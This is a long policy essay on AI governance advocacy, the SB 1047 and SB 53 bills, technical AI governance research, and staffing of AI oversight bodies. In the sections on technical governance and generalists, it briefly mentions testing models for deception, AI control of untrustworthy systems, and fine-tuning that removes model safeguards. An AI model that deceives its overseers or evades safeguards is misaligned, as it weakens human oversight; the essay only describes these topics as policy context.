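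The lobbyists still kept about three-quarters of their revenue. Some of the revenue they lost may also have depended on knowledge, such as which arguments that senator found persuasive.

Neither study measures influence on policy, and what a client pays for a meeting or a memo may not reflect its effect on the law. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, by Bombardini and Trebbi, names the effect of lobbying on governments' policy choices as one of the field's main unresolved problems of method. The two studies do show that clients pay for contacts, and a young AI policy group with none should probably hire someone who has them.

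### What legislators and their staff ask for

A few field experiments come closer to measuring influence. The CeSIA essay cites one in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The essay infers that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will do almost nothing, so advocates must repeat themselves. But the result may not apply to staffers, because voters have usually heard of the issue already and a staffer may have no view on an obscure bill.

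Experiments on legislators are more encouraging, and show that information about policy or about voters can influence what they do. In an American state legislature, the political scientist Adam Zelizer found that briefing randomly chosen members on particular bills made them more likely to co-sponsor those bills. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen legislators a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion.

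To test whether campaign donations improve access to officials, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman helped an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the office knew that the visitors were campaign donors. None of these experiments concerned AI, and co-sponsoring a bill is much less politically risky for a legislator than fighting a powerful industry.

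First-hand accounts from AI advocates suggest that legislative offices mostly need basic information. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with at least five congressional offices, some on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following February, a representative did not know that people cannot simply look inside a large language model to see how it reaches its answers. In April, the director of a district office asked him for materials explaining what a data center is.

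Someone with modest technical literacy could have handled all of these conversations, though the one about whistleblowers also required some knowledge of employment law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe's meetings may have helped, but several other groups were also pushing for these protections.

Advocates in Britain report similar ignorance among lawmakers, but more measurable success. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour writes that his side briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Policy experts had warned that talk of extinction would put politicians off, but he thinks most lawmakers had not heard of the problem. Lawmakers who accept such a briefing are probably more sympathetic than average,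 though, and signing a statement is much easier than passing a law.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had less success in an earlier attempt in Britain. It held over a dozen meetings with policymakers and found that most of its ideas could not attract political support. Political skill alone would not have been enough to advance the two proposals it examined more closely, both meant to improve policymakers' understanding of risks from new technologies. The Centre judged them premature because academics did not agree on the nature of the problem.

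Advocates sometimes do need technical judgment. After Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model, European officials asked the head of CeSIA whether the alarm about it was just hype. The CeSIA head answered that the company was good at marketing and the claims were somewhat inflated, but the underlying trend was real. An adviser who can only repeat a company's press release, or who dismisses everything a company publishes, can't give that answer credibly.

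### SB 1047 and SB 53

California provides an unusually close comparison because Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two bills on the same subject from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. Wiener had already weakened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting lawsuits brought before any harm occurred.

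SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, and each violation can cost them up to $1 million. The law contains no general duty of care, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. A legislator who wanted companies to be liable for disasters would consider it a much smaller achievement.

The coalition also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI, Meta, Google and prominent investors opposed SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta made broadly positive statements after Newsom signed it.

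Technical experts disagreed about SB 1047 in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Governor Newsom could therefore have followed prominent experts whether he signed or vetoed it. After vetoing the bill, he asked Li and two other scholars to lead a working group, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Writing that report took expertise. Wiener made good political use of it the next month by expanding SB 53 along the same lines, which made the new bill awkward for Newsom to reject.

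Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on technical grounds, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he later signed, kept the compute threshold and added a test of company revenue, so it also misses small, dangerous models. The objection may never have been decisive, or Newsom may reasonably have minded a crude threshold less when it only triggered reporting requirements.

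National politics had also shifted by the time he signed. Congress still had no general law on AI safety, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI. The models were more capable, and the public had had another year to get used to them. With only two bills and this many differences between them, nobody can say how much the expert report, the lobbying or the weaker text contributed to the different outcome. A bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's supporters would help separate these causes, but some of those supporters backed SB 53 because it dropped the duties.

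## Technical specialists, policy generalists and the programmes that train them

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom brought in three scholars to lead a single report. Some researchers want governments to have a steadier supply of such experts, and have tried to make technical work for governance a specialism with its own research problems and jobs. If they succeed, lawyers and political staff may be able to leave most of the machine learning to these specialists.

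### From a forum post to a research agenda

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addressed people who thought they had to choose between technical AI safety research and non-technical policy work. It described another option, technical work mainly meant to help AI rules and agreements succeed. Examples included devices that detect very large training runs, software for auditing models, and equipment that finds hidden data centers by their heat. One expert in the area estimated that only 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing such work with a focus on large-scale AI risks.

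The argument was partly political. Countries won't rely on an agreement unless somebody can catch violators, but they may refuse inspections that expose their secrets. An engineer who finds a way to check compliance without exposing secrets can therefore make a deal possible.

Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and 31 co-authors later expanded the idea into *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a long list of research questions. The "technical analysis and tools" in their definition can come from mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences, so a cryptographer or a chip designer may be more useful than a machine-learning researcher.

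"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" arranges the problems in a grid of six capacities that help people govern AI and four targets to which they apply. The capacities are assessing systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning goals and laws into technical requirements (operationalization), and monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Operationalization and monitoring each span all four targets, while the other four capacities have a cell for each target, so the grid has 16 cells and two bands.

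One problem in the cell for verifying compute is how to find out where a chip is. The paper describes export-controlled AI chips as straightforward to smuggle, because nobody can tell where a chip has gone after export. One possible solution is to time how long a chip takes to answer a server. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. A trusted server there sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. A round trip to Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

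This works only if nobody can copy the key onto another machine, so the paper lists hard-to-fake chip identities as a separate open problem. A slow connection could also make an honest customer look like a smuggler. Even if the location check were perfect, politicians would still have to require it, decide what happens when a chip fails, and persuade foreign buyers that the United States won't use it to spy on them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in 2025 that would require location checks. Governments could also send inspectors to count the chips, which takes diplomacy but much less engineering.

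### Whether it is a separate field

Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors distinguish their field from AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems safer. The distinction depends on purpose more than method. A company that tests a model for deception in order to retrain it is doing safety research, but a regulator could run the same test to decide whether the company has broken a rule. Some of the catalogue's topics, such as models that resist harmful modification, could easily appear in a safety agenda. An update to the 2022 post also added what many people would call safety research: "AI control", or ways to oversee and constrain AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

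The boundary may matter more to funders and conference organizers than to anyone drafting a rule. There are some signs that a field is forming. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI research conferences, hosted workshops on technical AI governance in 2025 and 2026. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei justified the second workshop partly by noting that the field still lacked a consistent venue of its own.

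The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international agreement to restrict AI training, has a team for this work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the team's six papers at the second workshop. In one, Robi Rahman finds that a developer who spread a training run over many sites, in clusters too small for regulators to track, could pass 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware. This matters to legislators who plan to rely on a compute threshold. In another, Aaron Scher examines more than 20 ways to verify limits on AI research. One of the easiest, protecting whistleblowers, needs no new technology.

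The catalogue says that solving every problem on its list would not solve AI governance. It warns against "techno-solutionism", or relying on technical fixes for social problems that are often about values. It calls many of the tools hypothetical and does not claim that anyone can build them. It also notes that some goals conflict, since giving outsiders broad access to a model can make it less secure, and that a government could misuse chip monitoring for surveillance.

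In a comment on the 2022 post, a software engineer who had moved into AI policy similarly objected that the post described many tools but not who would use them or how to keep that use responsible. According to another commenter, engineers did political harm while designing a monitoring system for the treaty banning nuclear tests. They pursued more technical perfection than the governments needed, which delayed the negotiations and let opponents argue that the system's guarantees weren't good enough.

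Researchers have also covered the grid unevenly. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), two Harvard researchers screened 79,954 records of papers and found 12 that evaluated AI for foreign-policy work. Most concerned assessment, with little on access, verification or security. Twelve is a small number for a use of AI that could affect decisions about war, though comparing it with 79,954 exaggerates the gap because a great many of those records are ordinary machine-learning papers. The researchers also screened mainly titles and abstracts, and governments may keep their own evaluations secret.

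### What a generalist still needs to know

A policy adviser who can consult a good specialist still needs to know when to ask for help and to understand the answer well enough to notice what it leaves out.

*Techies Wanted*, a guide for people with technical backgrounds, tells a second-hand but plausible story about an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes only a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. This matters because anyone who can download a model can use fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. Learning this apparently shifted the policymaker towards restricting the open release of some models.

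A specialist could explain the one fact the policymaker needed in a minute, but the specialist also chose which fact to explain. Someone else might have said that open models help outside researchers find flaws, and the policymaker might have reached the opposite view. A generalist who knows a little about both arguments is harder to persuade with only one of them.

In *Do I need a technical background to work on AI Governance?*, Jamie B, a former machine-learning engineer who moved towards governance, answers "no, not really" but says that policy people should be willing to read slightly below the surface of a technical idea. For watermarking, that means reading a few papers and learning how reliable the methods are. Jamie B thinks knowing how AI companies train, test and release models, and how their engineers think, is more useful than taking an online course in machine learning. Friends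 who work as engineers can explain much of this. Jamie B calls this a quick take and doesn't defend most of the claims. A former engineer may also underestimate how hard those papers are for someone who has never trained a model.

In its review of technical governance, 80,000 Hours calls a quantitative background the main prerequisite for technical jobs. But it says that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington, and that explaining technical ideas clearly often matters more than being at the research frontier. For policy work in government and less technical organizations, it considers political and bureaucratic skills equally important.

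The evidence for the claim about modest degrees is thin. 80,000 Hours made the claim in almost the same words in an earlier article, *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, and attributed it to experts working in Washington. The newer version may draw on new interviews or only on the old ones.

*Techies Wanted* gives a similar standard for think tanks, where a computer science degree with a couple of AI classes is probably enough. For people who design monitoring hardware, it asks for much more, such as experience in chip design or cryptography. It also says most of the roles it covers don't require an extensive political background or unusually good social skills. A person can get a job without political skill and still need it to accomplish much there, so this doesn't necessarily contradict 80,000 Hours.

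*Techies Wanted* and the 80,000 Hours review both try to persuade technical people that they are more useful in policy than they think. That is good advice if such people do underrate themselves, but it doesn't mean a lawyer who wants to work on AI should get a computer science degree first.

Job advertisements are better evidence of what employers require. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) covers about 40 posts planned for 2027, in four categories. Technology specialists need expertise in areas such as model testing, AI security or computing hardware. Legal officers need a law degree, at least two or three years of relevant experience and knowledge of the legal problems that AI raises, but no machine-learning qualification. An understanding of AI is only an advantage for paralegals, as is knowledge of "AI-related policy or technology topics" for operations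 specialists. The specialists and lawyers will investigate cases together, so the office evidently expects them to understand each other.

### Fellowships

A policy fellowship is a funded placement or training programme that brings people into government or think-tank jobs. In its guide to policy research, 80,000 Hours describes fellowships as among the best ways to enter policy work. Many require an advanced degree, though some accept college graduates without one.

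Programmes differ in whom they recruit and what their fellows do. TechCongress recruits technologists and places them with members of Congress or committees, where they learn politics on the job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also accepts people whose expertise isn't technical. It trains its fellows in how policy is made and helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) have run shorter fellowships of about three months, in which people do research with a mentor. RAND, a large policy research organization, has brought fellows into its own research teams.

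These routes also depend on political decisions. The 80,000 Hours guide still recommends the Presidential Management Fellowship, a long-standing route into the US civil service, but President Trump ordered it closed in February 2025.

It is hard to tell how much any of these programmes achieve. 80,000 Hours also recommends a six-day course in AI governance from the training organization BlueDot Impact, and notes that alumni have gone on to work at RAND, CSET and GovAI. We can't tell from a list of employers how many people took the course or where the alumni would otherwise have worked. Competitive fellowships are also hard to judge, because they choose people who would probably have done well anyway. Suppose 80 percent of a programme's fellows get policy jobs. That is impressive if only 30 percent of the applicants who narrowly missed out do so, but not if 75 percent do. Programmes know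 who those applicants are and could ask them what jobs they got, but this would measure careers and not whether governments made better decisions.

Horizon has attracted the most criticism, mainly over its funding. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes, and that the resulting rules might favor leading AI companies with ties to the funder. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies and that host offices choose the fellows and direct their work.

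Horizon's reply answers the charge that it gives fellows instructions, but a funder doesn't need to instruct anyone if its programme mostly attracts people who already share its concerns. An office without its own AI expert may also rely heavily on a fellow who costs it nothing. Outside funding for congressional staff is not new, though. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a fellowship in Congress since 1973. An office without a fellow may also get its technical advice from lobbyists instead.

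The same funder also supports some of the career advice. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends both the Horizon fellowship and a careers website that Horizon runs. 80,000 Hours discloses this funding. The recommendations may still be good, but they aren't independent evidence that the fellowship works.

### Staff, panels and contractors

Governments can hire experts, consult a panel of outsiders, or pay another organization to do the technical work. Britain has done the most hiring. Its AI Security Institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. About 90 of them were technical, so nearly two-thirds did other work, even at this very technical institution. The institute now reports more than 100 technical staff.

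The EU AI Office has found hiring harder. It employs only EU citizens, and its recruitment takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It also pays less. *Regulating AI Agents* puts base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute. The EU office pays policy staff on the same scale as technical staff, while the British institute pays them $49,000 to $74,000, which amounts to a large premium for technical skill. Low taxes on EU salaries narrow the gap somewhat, but the testing organization METR offers engineers $200,000 to $340,000.

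The EU office has grown anyway. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports a Commission statement that more than 40 people work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the Act have 71 staff in total. Filling all 40 planned posts would bring that to about 111, far short of the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for.

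But since August 2, 2026, the EU office has had the legal power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, where necessary, access to the models themselves. The British institute has more technical staff but no comparable law to enforce, so its experts depend more on companies' cooperation.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had less money and less stability. The center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models for national security risks. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considered CAISI's $15 million operating budget too small for its tasks. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

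The center has also had trouble making its findings public. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in June about reports of orders to the center to stop publishing its test results. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had stopped publishing its research by November and its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. Being closer to the president might give these experts more influence, but however good the engineers are, Congress and the public can't use test results that aren't published.

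Outside panels can attract professors who would not take a civil service job. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk at EU level. The office's own staff still have to assess the alert and build a case that would survive in court, which part-time advisers can't do for them.

Contractors can do more of the daily work, but there aren't many of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the office's own staff. Evaluators also need enough access to the models. Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors cite research finding that tests can mislead when evaluators see a model's answers but not its inner workings. Secure hardware might let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it,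 though there are few working examples.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a compromise, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. Outside organizations run such centers, so the centers can usually pay more than the civil service, and their long-term relationship with the government gives them more time to learn what it needs. The department would still need some experts of its own, because it is much easier to judge a technical proposal, or the people offering to carry it out, if you know the subject. The 2022 post made the same point about grants.
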